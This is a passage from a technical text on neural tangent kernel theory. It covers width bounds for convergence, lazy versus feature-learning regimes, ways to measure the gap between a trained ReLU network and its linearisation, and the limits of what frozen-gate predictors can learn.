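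Their condition is the margin γ by which some infinite-width predictor gets every training label right. As described earlier, sampling that predictor at the m starting vectors gives a direction U in weight space, of length at most 1, with nearly the same margin. Moving a distance D from W0 along U changes each linear prediction by about Dγ towards its label. The move has to overcome the random starting output, which is at most √(2 ln(4n/δ)), and leave a prediction large enough for a small loss. Ji and Telgarsky show that

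D = 4·(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ

brings the loss at the reference point W0 + DU below ε/4. This distance depends on n, δ and the target loss ε only through logarithms.

They then compare gradient descent with this reference point, using the loss with the gates frozen at the current weights, which is convex. If the network's loss is more than twice the reference point's loss under the same gates, a step of size at most 1 moves the weights closer to the reference point. The weights cannot keep moving closer in this way for long, because the initial distance is at most D.

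This comparison also limits how far the weights move. The derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds the loss in absolute value. Summing over all steps, Ji and Telgarsky show that no weight vector moves further than 4D/(γ√m). A bound that treated each step separately would grow with the number of steps. With so little movement, few gates flip, and the reference point keeps most of its margin. The same kind of contradiction as before then completes the proof.

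The average training loss over the first 2D²/(ηε) steps, where η is the step size, is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − 3δ, provided that

m ≥ 4096·D²/γ⁶ = 65,536·(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))²/γ⁸.

With the margin fixed and ε = δ = 0.1, increasing the training set from 1,000 inputs to a million raises this width by about a third. The width required by the n⁶ condition would rise by a factor of 10¹⁸, even if λ0 stayed the same.

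The margin γ can depend strongly on the data, though. Ji and Telgarsky bound it for a task called noisy 2-XOR. Exactly one of the first two input coordinates is nonzero, and the label depends only on which one. The other d − 2 coordinates have random signs and the same magnitude as the nonzero one. No linear function of the input can solve this task, because x and −x have the same label. The gradient features solve it with a margin of at least 1/(60d). Since there are 2^d possible inputs, 1/γ can be as small as order ln n.

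For random labels, they prove that with probability 0.9 the margin is at most 1/√(20n). The factor 1/γ⁸ is then at least (20n)⁴, so the width is again polynomial in n. Here is what the formula gives for 100 training inputs and ε = δ = 0.1:

| Task | Margin γ | Width in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable inputs with a linear margin of 0.5 | at least 0.25 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Random labels | at most 0.022 | at least 6 × 10¹⁹ |
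| Noisy 2-XOR, d = 20 | at least 1/1,200 | 2 × 10³¹ |

Noisy 2-XOR gives a worse result than random labels here because its margin bound has a large constant and 100 is a small sample. The XOR bound does not depend on n, whereas the random-label margin shrinks as n grows and falls below 1/1,200 at 72,000 inputs. "Polylogarithmic" therefore describes how the width grows with n when the labels follow a learnable rule, but the width can still be large.

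The theorem covers cases where the eigenvalue argument fails. The full set of noisy 2-XOR inputs consists of opposite pairs x and −x. With more than d pairs, λ0 = 0, so Du and colleagues' theorem does not apply. The margin is still positive because both inputs in each pair have the same label.

Any proof based on the starting features must require a width that depends on the margin. Ji and Telgarsky take four noisy 2-XOR inputs that differ only in the first two coordinates, with d ≥ 20. If the width is at most √(d − 2)/4, then with probability ½ no linear predictor in the starting features classifies all four correctly. For d = 1,602, this applies to networks of up to 10 units. The necessary width thus grows at least as 1/√γ, while the sufficient width in the theorem grows as 1/γ⁸. A narrower network might still learn the task, but it would have to change its gates.

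### A machine-checked proof for smooth activations

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proves a convergence theorem of this kind in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from its definitions. The network has two layers, both of which train, with fixed biases and paired initialisation. With probability at least 1 − δ, gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies

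‖y − u(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖²·exp(−λ0t/2),

where λ0 is now the smallest eigenvalue for the expected kernel of both layers. The only assumption about the data, apart from bounded inputs, is that λ0 is positive.

Lean also checks the contradiction argument that resolves the circular dependence between movement and stability. An earlier version of the work assumed the bound on each unit's movement, but the final version derives it. The existence of the gradient flow, which informal proofs usually assume, needed a separate proof.

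The theorem comes with explicit constants, so one can calculate the width it requires. Zhu does this for the activation tanh with δ = 0.01 and random inputs on a sphere:

| Training inputs | Input dimension | Width for a stable start | Width for the full theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 16 | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The ranges come from different random draws of the inputs. Keeping the kernel stable during training requires about ten million times more units than getting a good starting kernel. The width needed for stability grows as n⁴/λ0⁴ when the targets have constant size, the same order as the Hoeffding estimate above. Zhu also finds a sharper bound for the starting kernel, which reduces the estimated width for an error of 0.3 with 32 inputs from 1.7 million to between 14,000 and 18,000. This doesn't lower the width that the full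 theorem requires, because the stability condition is much stricter.

The theorem excludes the ReLU because its proof needs an activation whose slope changes at a bounded rate. Zhu leaves the extension to non-smooth activations for future work, so the flip-counting proofs do not yet have a machine-checked counterpart.

Writing the argument in Lean also required choosing how to measure the movement of the weights, a choice that informal proofs tend to skip. If we use the largest movement of any unit, all m units can move that far at once, so the second derivative can be of order √m. For a movement of order 1, Taylor's theorem then gives an error of order √m, which is useless. If we use the Euclidean distance over all weights, the second derivative is of order 1/√m, so a movement of order 1 gives an error of order 1/√m. The first measure also gives this error if each unit moves by only order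 1/√m, because √m·(1/√m)² = 1/√m. Bounds on individual units and on the total movement are therefore not interchangeable, as the ReLU's two error rates also show.

### Cross-entropy and growing outputs

With squared error, training stops changing the network once its outputs reach their targets. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, has no such stopping point when the target probability of each correct label is 1. The network's raw outputs, called logits, are converted into probabilities, and a probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite logit. For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss.

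For a single training input with label +1 and a constant kernel value of ½, the output u follows du/dt = ½/(1 + e^u) under gradient flow. Starting from zero, u reaches about 6.2 at t = 1,000 and 13.1 at t = 1,000,000. It grows like the logarithm of time, so the weights must keep moving, though ever more slowly. At any finite width, they eventually move too far for the flip-counting argument to apply.

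Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks with all layers trained. At every finite width, the kernel at some point during training differs from its infinite-width limit by at least λ0/(2n²) for some pair of inputs. They argue by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive, and the outputs on all training inputs would grow without bound. Some weights, and therefore the kernel, would then also grow without bound, which contradicts the assumption.

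The guaranteed difference is only 0.000005 for n = 100 and λ0 = 0.1, but increasing the width does not remove it. The change is clearer in the experiments, where a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units learned alternating labels for six points on a circle. Its outputs at all six points kept growing over 10,000 passes through the data, and its kernel moved away from the initial one. Whether the kernel grows to infinity remains open.

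In a two-layer network with only W trained, the kernel cannot grow like this, because its entries never exceed 1 for inputs of length 1. It changes when gates flip. Once a weight vector has moved much farther than its starting length, its starting direction has little influence on the gate.

This is compatible with Ji and Telgarsky's result. They fix a target loss, which fixes the number of steps, and then choose a sufficient width, whereas Yu and colleagues fix the width and let training continue forever. Ji and Telgarsky's result is more relevant to a practitioner who stops at a reasonable loss.

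Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, find two ways to keep the linear approximation valid for all training time. One adds a penalty of ½β‖W − W0‖² to the loss. Gradient flow never increases the penalized loss, so the penalty never exceeds the starting loss L(0), and the weights move a distance of at most √(2L(0)/β) at any width. For 100 inputs in two classes, a starting output of zero and β = 0.01, the bound is about 118.

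The other way is to use soft targets, which give every class a positive probability. For a target probability of 0.9, the best logit is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, so training has a finite solution to approach. In both cases, Plenk and colleagues prove that the network stays within order (log m)^c/√m of its linearised version, where c depends on the architecture. The bound holds at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region. With soft targets and several classes, it holds up to a constant added to all logits, which does not affect the probabilities.

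With the penalty, the fitted predictor looks much like kernel ridge regression. For two classes, it is

f(z; W0) + Σ_i α_i K(x_i, z), with α_i = (p_i − q_i)/β,

where p_i is the target probability and q_i the fitted one. The q_i depend on the α_i in turn, so one has to solve for them numerically instead of with a single linear system.

They tested both remedies by training a four-layer network to tell odd from even MNIST digits, following one of Yu and colleagues' experiments. With ordinary labels, the kernel values at three inputs diverged. With soft targets, they settled noticeably away from their starting values. A penalty of β = 0.01 kept them almost constant, even at a fairly small width. Soft targets evidently need a wider network for the same accuracy. This fits the theorem, in which the required width grows as the targets approach 0 and 1.

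Plenk and colleagues assume an activation with two continuous derivatives, so their theorem does not cover the ReLU. Part of their argument still applies, because the penalty also limits the total movement of a ReLU network's weights under gradient flow. The bound of order B^(4/3)/m^(1/6) therefore holds at the trained weights. But with B = 118, this bound falls below 1 only at about 4 × 10¹⁶ units, ignoring constants. It also compares the two models at the same weights and does not show that training them separately would lead them to the same ones.

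## Measuring how closely a trained network follows the linear predictor

The convergence proofs require far more hidden units than real networks have, so they do not show whether a particular network behaves like its linear predictor. One can test this by saving the starting weights W0, training the network, and fitting the linearised network to the same data with the same loss, learning rate and number of steps. Both models give identical outputs before the first step, so comparing those outputs is a useful check on the code.

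### A test protocol

Let g_r(x; W) be the gate of unit r on input x, and let f_t and l_t be the outputs of the network and the linear predictor at time t. Four quantities describe how far apart they are:

- The flipped share is (1/(nm)) Σ_i Σ_r |g_r(x_i; W) − g_r(x_i; W0)|, computed separately for training and held-out inputs.
- The kernel change is ‖K(t) − K(0)‖_F / ‖K(0)‖_F, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
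- The largest movement is the maximum over r of ‖w_r(t) − w_r(0)‖.
- The relative gap is ‖f_t − l_t‖ / ‖l_t − f_0‖, with the outputs on all held-out inputs collected into vectors.

The relative gap is the gap between the two models divided by how far the predictor has moved. Without the division, the gap would be small whenever neither model had learned much, because both start from the same place.

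In the four-unit example, no gate flips on x or x', so the flipped share on the training inputs and the kernel change are both zero. The largest movement is 0.88. On the held-out input z, half the gates flip, and the linear predictor rises from 0.14 to 0.739 while the network reaches 0.679. The relative gap is therefore 0.060/0.599, or 10%, which measurements on the training inputs alone would not show.

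Even the gap understates the change, because the flips of units 2 and 3 at z mostly cancel. If both had acted in the same direction, the gap would have been 68%. A small gap on only a few held-out inputs can be luck, so the spread over many inputs is worth reporting along with the average.

The flipped share counts every flip equally, although a unit that has barely crossed its boundary hardly affects the output. It also compares only two moments, so it misses gates that flip and then flip back between them.

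The kernel change can be zero even when the features have changed. If one unit turns off for two inputs and another turns on for both, the number of active units they share stays the same. Large eigenvalues also dominate this measure. For two inputs 1° apart, a 1% kernel change can be more than three times the smaller eigenvalue, which determines how the predictor separates them.

Conversely, multiplying the whole kernel by a constant gives a large kernel change but only alters the speed of training, not the minimum-norm solution. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, therefore also measure the kernel's rotation,

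1 − ⟨K(t), K(0)⟩_F / (‖K(t)‖_F ‖K(0)‖_F),

which is zero if the kernel has only been rescaled. Here ⟨·,·⟩_F multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products.

The largest movement of any unit's weight vector does not account for direction or starting length. A vector of length 100 can move by 1 without flipping many gates, while the same movement can reverse a vector of length 0.5. The largest movement is also a poor measure of how much the layer moves as a whole. Fitting a fixed set of residuals e takes a total movement of about √(eᵀK⁻¹e), which does not shrink as the layer gets wider but spreads over more units.

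St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a text data set and measured how much its activations changed, both in total and in individual units. At a width of 10,000, the last hidden layer's activations moved a total distance of 4.9, and the largest change in any one unit was 0.096. At a width of 30,000, the figures were 10.6 and 0.138. St-Arnaud and colleagues conclude that individual changes vanish while their total does not. The data fit the claim about the total, but the largest individual change rose with width. St-Arnaud and colleagues did not compare the network with its linear predictor, so neither figure shows whether it left lazy training.

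Measuring the gap between the trained network and the linear predictor at several widths m shows whether it shrinks as the network gets wider. The proofs suggest that the gap shrinks as 1/√m, so quadrupling the width should roughly halve it. A gap that doesn't shrink suggests a problem with scaling.

### Training only the biases

Chaudhari and Moura (2026) took most of these measurements in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*. They drew the hidden weights, biases and output signs at random and trained only the biases, so the features are the gates alone. The kernel is then a constant times the share of units active on both inputs, without the factor x·x' that appears when the hidden weights are trained.

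Training is exactly least squares on the activation patterns as long as no unit switches on or off for any training input. Each training input sets a threshold that a unit's bias must exceed for the unit to be active. With 30 training inputs, the thresholds divide each bias's range into 31 intervals, and the features change only when a bias crosses into another interval. Training is therefore a sequence of least-squares problems, with a new one each time a unit switches on or off for a training input.

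For the experiment, Chaudhari and Moura drew 30 training inputs and 500 test inputs uniformly from the unit sphere in R⁵, with targets sin(2x₁) + ½x₂². They ran 3,000 steps of gradient descent on all the training data, with a learning rate of 1 divided by the starting kernel's largest eigenvalue. The relative gap in the last column compares the network with the least-squares predictor whose gates never change:

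| Width | Flipped share | Flips per training input | Kernel change | Starting kernel's distance from its limit | Relative gap on test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.125 | 32 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 17% |
| 1,024 | 0.056 | 57 | 0.021 | 0.038 | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.029 | 117 | 0.0077 | 0.018 | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 0.014 | 231 | 0.0028 | 0.0079 | 1.5% |

The number of flips grew as m^0.48 and the flipped share fell as m^−0.52, close to the exponents of ½ and −½ in their theorem. The flipped share was almost the same on test and training inputs. Unlike in the four-unit example, both sets came from the same distribution and the training inputs covered the sphere fairly well.

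The kernel change fell as m^−0.75, faster than the theorem requires. Chaudhari and Moura point out that a flip on one input affects a kernel entry only if the unit is also active on the other input, and that opposite flips can cancel. Cancellation can account for the exponent. If about √m gates flip on an input and each is equally likely to open or close, the net change in the number of active units is of order m^(1/4). Dividing by m gives m^(−3/4).

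The relative gap is about three to five times the kernel change at every width, so the narrowest network's kernel change of 6.5% understates its gap from the linear predictor. At 16,384 units, the starting kernel's distance from its infinite-width limit was almost three times the distance it moved during training. A network's own starting gates are therefore a better choice than the limiting kernel for reproducing that particular network. Encouragingly, reaching a gap of 2% took about 4,000 units, far fewer than Zhu's theorem for smooth activations requires.

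Much of this carries over to networks with trained hidden weights. A kernel entry still changes only through flips, now by at most |x·x'|/m per flip, and the same argument gives about √m flips per input. The numbers do not carry over, because a bias update shifts a unit's pre-activation equally on every input, whereas in an update to w_r, each training input shifts the pre-activation on x in proportion to its inner product with x. A training input perpendicular to x therefore has no direct effect on that pre-activation.

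Gates alone are also weaker features. In the four-unit example, their Gram matrix has rows (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and its smallest eigenvalue is 0.11 instead of 0.44. For inputs of length 1, multiplying the entries by x·x' never lowers the smallest eigenvalue. Training only the biases gives two inputs with the same activation pattern, however far apart, the same correction until a gate separates them, whereas training the hidden weights can correct them differently from the start.

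### Earlier measurements with trained hidden weights

In 2018, Du and colleagues tested their convergence theorem on 1,000 random inputs from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with labels drawn from a standard normal distribution. They trained the hidden weights for 100 epochs with a fixed step size and recorded the share of ReLU activations that flipped and the largest distance any hidden weight vector moved. In wider networks, both measures were smaller and the training error fell faster. They attribute the faster training to a more stable Gram matrix with a larger smallest eigenvalue.

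These trends agree with the later bias-only results, but a linear predictor can fit this task easily. Random inputs in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The Gram matrix's eigenvalues then lie between about 0.25 and 1.25, by the earlier approximation for such inputs, so no component of the error takes long to fit. Because the labels are random, the experiment also cannot test predictions on new inputs, and it did not compare the trained network with the linear predictor.

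### Output scale and starting weights

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the loss falls substantially while the gradient features hardly change. They show that multiplying the output by a large factor can make almost any model train this way, so width is only one of the things that keep a network lazy.

Suppose we subtract the network's starting output and multiply the difference by α. Each weight vector then has to move only 1/α as far to make the same correction. In the four-unit example, fitting the data changes unit 2's pre-activation at z from 0.28 to −0.47, a shift of 0.75. With any α above 2.7, the shift is less than 0.28, so the gate stays open. Unit 3's gate stays closed too, so the network and the linear predictor agree exactly at z.

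We can repeat the earlier flip calculation with this factor. If C/√m bounds each unit's movement at α = 1, the average error is at most

0.8C²/(α√m).

Doubling α tightens this bound as much as quadrupling the width. Chizat and colleagues prove the same 1/α dependence for smooth models over a fixed training time. The kernel also grows as α², so the learning rate has to be divided by α² to keep the training speed the same.

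Mean-field scaling replaces the output factor 1/√m with 1/m, which is equivalent to setting α = 1/√m. The error bound is then 0.8C² at every width, so adding units no longer makes the network lazy.

Larger starting weights have a similar effect because they put pre-activations further from their boundaries. If only the hidden weights train and the starting output is zero, multiplying the starting hidden weights by κ is equivalent to setting α = κ. If both layers train and both start κ times larger, the equivalent α is κ². Chizat and colleagues trained 50-unit ReLU networks to imitate a network with three hidden units, using 1,000 inputs in 100 dimensions. As they increased the starting weights, the test error rose, then levelled off at the linearised model's error.

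Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, work out which combinations of scales lead to lazy training when both layers train. They use two exponents:

- m^(−γ) is the output factor times the standard deviations of both layers' starting weights.
- m^(−γ') is the output layer's standard deviation divided by the hidden layer's.

They then measure how far the hidden weights move relative to their initial length. As the width grows, this ratio goes to zero if γ < 1 or γ' > γ − 1, and to infinity if γ > 1 and γ' < γ − 1. In their experiments, the active units' weight vectors gather in a few directions when the ratio goes to infinity. On the boundary, the ratio stays of order 1.

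| Starting scales | γ | γ' | Behaviour as the width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output factor 1/√m, standard normal weights | ½ | 0 | Lazy |
| LeCun or He initialisation | ½ | ½ | Lazy |
| Xavier initialisation | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |
| Output factor 1/m, standard normal weights | 1 | 0 | On the boundary |

Two common initialisations can thus behave differently in wide networks. The condition γ' > γ − 1 relies on the output weights growing to fit the data, so with fixed output signs only γ < 1 matters. Luo and colleagues tested the boundary on a one-dimensional task with four training points and widths from 1,000 to 40,000, and found it close to the theoretical prediction. However, the exponents describe a limit, and at a single width the omitted constants can matter more than the exponents.

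### Learning rate and training time

With squared error, gradient descent on the linear predictor diverges at learning rates above 2 divided by the Gram matrix's largest eigenvalue, but a wide network can still converge. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) describes a "catapult" phase above this threshold, in which the loss first rises and the largest eigenvalue then falls until the learning rate is stable. The network then converges with a different kernel from the one it started with. The theory predicts convergence up to about twice the threshold, and the networks in the experiments converged at even higher rates.

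*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains the initial rise. In a wide network, each step barely changes the kernel until the output grows to order √m, at which point the changes become large enough to lower the eigenvalue. In a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output signs, the eigenvalue can fall only if gates flip.

In ordinary networks, the largest eigenvalue often rises during training until it reaches a threshold set by the learning rate, then fluctuates around it. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured the kernel's alignment with the targets, yᵀKy/(‖y‖²‖K‖_F), during this stage. Larger learning rates led to higher final alignment in a fully connected network and a small vision transformer, even though they trained each network to about the same loss. In the fully connected network,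 alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.0065 per step while the eigenvalue was falling, and by at most 0.0003 per step while it was rising. The change in the kernel therefore favours the function the network is learning and is not just noise.

Longer training also gives the weights more time to move. Correcting an error of size e along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ requires moving the weights a distance of e/√λ. For two inputs 1° apart, correcting a difference between their errors takes about 19 times as much movement as correcting an equally large error that they share. Gradient descent corrects error components with small eigenvalues last, so the final part of training can cause a large share of the flips while barely lowering the error.

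For smooth models and squared error, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between the trained network and the linear predictor by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of steps. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) finds that training stays linear for a time proportional to √m times the output scale. The network remains in lazy training if the error reaches zero before then, but with cross-entropy and ordinary labels it eventually leaves.

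### Networks used in practice

*Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) noted that wide networks trained with large initial learning rates often outperform the infinite-width kernel. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) studied kernel change, the loss landscape and linearised training together.

Chizat and colleagues made a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 with widened versions of two standard convolutional networks. They obtained the linearised versions by multiplying the output by 10⁷, and confirmed that practically no gates had flipped:

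| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |

The linearised networks failed to fit even the training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, so part of the difference comes from slow optimisation rather than the features. Other linear methods without learned features reached 82% to 84% accuracy, and a linearised convolutional network designed to avoid the conditioning problem reached 77.4%. The standard networks did better than all of these. Later experiments also vary output scale to move between lazy training and feature learning, including *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), which uses VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

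*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* reports that, in its tests, fully connected networks generally performed better with lazy training, while convolutional networks performed better when their kernel changed during training.

Matveev and colleagues trained convolutional and fully connected networks with 2 to 32 layers to tell aeroplanes from frogs. They set the learning rate to half the catapult threshold, so the kernels changed without training being unstable at the start. The kernel generally rotated more in networks with a higher ratio of depth to width. With small starting weights and 256 channels, the kernel varied little between random starts at any depth, but its rotation during training grew tenfold as they added layers. In the shallow, wide convolutional networks, the kernel kept its direction but changed in size by an amount comparable to its starting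 size. The relative kernel change alone would therefore not distinguish these networks from ones whose features had changed.

Depth can also make a network lazier. In transformers, each block adds a correction to its input. If L blocks each scale their correction by L^(−α), the nonlinear part of a block's change is L^(α−1) times the size of the linear part, according to *Don't be lazy* (2025). With 100 blocks and α = ½, that factor is 0.1, while with α = 1 both parts have the same order of magnitude. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) compared α = 0, ½ and 1, and only α = 1 gave systematically lower validation loss as depth increased.

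Language-model pretraining seems far from lazy. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters using six optimisers, and after 5,000 steps both the weights and the hidden states had moved far from their starting values. Lazy training requires small movements, so these results are inconsistent with it, although they do not measure the gap to a linear predictor. Increasing the width may not bring every architecture closer to its linear predictor. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that the distance between an attention model and its NTK predictor increases with width.

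Fine-tuning may be different. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites evidence that language models stay close to their linearisation when fine-tuned. Their features then come from pretrained weights instead of random ones, so a linear predictor can be accurate without explaining how the network learned them.

### Diagnosing a large gap

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
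|---|---|---|
| The models disagree before the first step | The code omits the starting output or takes the gates from different weights | Use f(x; W0) and the starting gates in both models |
| Few flips on training inputs, many on held-out inputs | The held-out inputs lie in regions that the training data do not cover | Measure the gap on the inputs that matter; increase the width or output scale |
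| The gap does not shrink as the width grows | The output factor is 1/m, or the starting weights shrink with width | Use 1/√m and starting weights of constant size |
| The loss rises sharply at first, then falls | The learning rate is above 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue | Lower the learning rate |
| The kernel change is small but the gap is large | The kernel changed along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues | Look for near-duplicate inputs; add a ridge penalty to both models or stop both earlier |
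| The kernel change is large but the rotation is small | The kernel has mostly changed in size | Compare the models at equal training loss instead of equal time |
| The gap keeps growing after the training error is low | Cross-entropy keeps pushing the outputs up | Stop at a chosen loss, use soft targets or penalise movement from W0 |
| The gap is large and the network predicts much better | The network has learned features that suit the task | Keep the network, or give the linear model better gates |
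| The gap is small but both models predict poorly | The starting features do not suit the task | Choose or learn different gates |

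## What a linear predictor in these features can and cannot learn

A trained network can agree closely with its linear predictor and still predict badly, because the starting features limit both. With frozen gates, the linear predictor cannot learn some functions at any width, and for others it needs far more units or training inputs than a network whose gates change during training.

### The odd part is always linear

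Every function g is the sum of an even part, ½(g(x) + g(−x)), and an odd part, ½(g(x) − g(−x)). A linear predictor in the gradient features has the form

g(x) = Σ_r 1{w_r·x > 0}·(v_r·x),

where w_r is unit r's starting vector and v_r is its fitted vector times a_r/√m. Unless x lies exactly on a boundary, each unit is active on exactly one of x and −x. Therefore

g(x) − g(−x) = Σ_r (1{w_r·x > 0} + 1{w_r·x < 0})·(v_r·x) = (Σ_r v_r)·x.

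The odd part of the predictor f, (f(x) − f(−x))/2, is a linear function of x for any width, fitted weights and training data. In the four-unit example, the minimum-norm predictor outputs 1 at (0.6, 0.8) and −0.5 at (−0.6, −0.8). Its odd part is about 0.26x₁ + 0.74x₂, which equals 0.75 at (0.6, 0.8), half the difference between the two outputs.

For example, the predictor cannot fit cos(3θ) at six points on the unit circle placed at multiples of 60°, where the target alternates between 1 and −1. The target is odd, so the predictor's odd part would have to match it at all six points. That odd part is linear, and the unit vector at 60° is the sum of the unit vectors at 0° and 120°, so its value at 60° must equal the sum of its values at 0° and 120°. That sum would be 2, but the target at 60° is −1. The least-squares fit outputs 0 at all six points, however many units it uses.

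The conflict arises because the points come in opposite pairs. It may not appear in a sample without such pairs, because an even function can then match an odd target at the training inputs. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) reports fitting the output weights of a 2,000-unit network without biases to 51 points from cos(3θ). The network passed through every point but interpolated badly between them. When they trained the hidden weights of a 4,000-unit network on such odd targets, 1,800 iterations made no significant difference to the error.

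A two-layer ReLU network without biases cannot represent nonlinear odd functions, even if its gates change during training. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) point out in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, so such a network is a linear function plus an even one for all weights. The restriction therefore comes from the architecture rather than from the linear approximation. They also show that deeper networks without biases can represent nonlinear odd functions.

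The same limit is visible in the infinite-width kernel derived earlier. For inputs of length 1 with inner product t, it is

K∞ = t/4 + t·arcsin(t)/(2π).

Since arcsin is an odd function, t·arcsin(t) is even. Replacing x with −x therefore changes only the sign of the kernel's t/4 term, so the odd part of a kernel predictor Σ_i α_i K∞(x_i, x) is ¼(Σ_i α_i x_i)·x.

### How a bias removes the restriction

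If each unit also has a trainable bias that starts at zero, the starting gates stay the same, but each gate becomes an extra feature and the predictor gains a sum Σ_r c_r·1{w_r·x > 0}. A gate equals ½ + ½·sign(w_r·x), so this sum is a constant plus an odd function that jumps at every boundary. With many units, these sums can approximate a wide range of odd functions, up to the constant.

Three gates and a constant are enough for the six-point task. The gates belong to units whose vectors point towards 0°, 60° and 120°, and their coefficients are −2, 2 and −2. The constant is 1, which is the sum of the gates of any two opposite units. At 0°, the first two gates are open and the output is −2 + 2 + 1 = 1. At 60°, all three are open and the output is −1. The output is also correct at the other four points.

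Basri and colleagues append a 1 to each input and rescale the result to length 1. With biases that start at zero, the limiting kernel becomes

(1 + t)(π − θ)/(4π) = (1 + t)·(1/8 + arcsin(t)/(4π)),

where θ is the angle between the original inputs. The new term arcsin(t)/(4π) contains every odd power of t, which supplies the missing functions.

### Smooth functions are easier to learn

For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the constant function and the waves sin(kθ) and cos(kθ), where θ is now the position on the circle. The eigenvalue for frequency k determines how fast gradient descent learns waves of that frequency. The eigenvalues below come from formulas derived by Basri and colleagues and are expressed as averages over the circle. For n evenly spaced inputs, the Gram matrix's eigenvalues are about n times as large.

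| Frequency k | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 0.176 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 0.0038 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

The nonzero eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k² with frequency k, so gradient flow takes about seven times as long to learn frequency 10 as frequency 4. To test this, Basri and colleagues counted the training steps needed to reduce the error to 5% of its starting value. In two-layer networks, the count grew as k^2.15 without biases (for even frequencies) and as k^1.94 with them. It grew as k^1.94 in a network with five hidden layers and as k^2.11 in a residual network with ten, so roughly quadratic growth also occurs in deep networks that the two-layer theory doesn't cover.

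On a sphere in d dimensions, polynomials called spherical harmonics replace the waves, and their degree k replaces frequency. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, show that the kernel for training both layers of a network without biases has eigenvalues that fall as k^(−d) for even k and are zero for odd k ≥ 3. The gradients with respect to the hidden weights produce this rate. The output-layer features alone give k^(−d−2), so they suppress high frequencies more strongly.

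The slower decay makes gradient features better suited to functions that change abruptly. If two inputs of length 1 are a small distance δ apart, their gradient features are a distance of order √δ apart, because a few gates differ between them. A linear predictor can therefore change by order √δ times the length of its weights. With output-layer features, the change is at most of order δ. Bietti and Mairal show that an even function with about d/2 bounded derivatives lies in the space of the gradient-feature kernel, meaning that an infinitely wide predictor with finite weights can represent it. For the output-layer kernel, about d/2 + 1 bounded derivatives are enough.

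Functions with fewer derivatives need weight vectors with larger norms. In Bietti and Mairal's bounds, halving the worst-case approximation error for an even Lipschitz function with d = 10 multiplies the required norm by about 16 with gradient features and 32 with output-layer features, ignoring logarithms. A larger norm is a disadvantage when data are scarce, because the generalisation bound of Arora and colleagues grows in proportion to it. Bietti and Mairal therefore suggest that smoother kernels may do better on small samples.

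### What the eigenvalues mean for sample size

In high dimensions, the number of harmonics of each degree matters more than the decay in their total from one degree to the next. The kernel's value at t = 1 is ½ in any dimension, and it is split among all the harmonics. For d = 100, the 100 linear functions have a total of 0.25, or 0.0025 each. The 5,049 harmonics of degree 2 have a total of about 0.16, or 0.00003 each, and the 4.4 million harmonics of degree 4 have a total of about 0.03, or 6 × 10⁻⁹ each.

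Components whose degree is too high to learn at a given sample size together act like a ridge penalty, because they add a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of the Gram matrix. A component becomes learnable when its eigenvalue times the number of training inputs, n, exceeds this amount. A rough estimate is several thousand training inputs for degree 2 and more than ten million for degree 4.

For a fixed dimension and a growing sample, the overall decay of the eigenvalues gives a rate. If we list the eigenvalues of the NTK from largest to smallest, the i-th one falls as i^(−β) with β = (d + 1)/d, according to *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023), which covers general input regions instead of only spheres. With well-chosen early stopping, the squared error then falls as

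n^(−sβ/(sβ + 1)),

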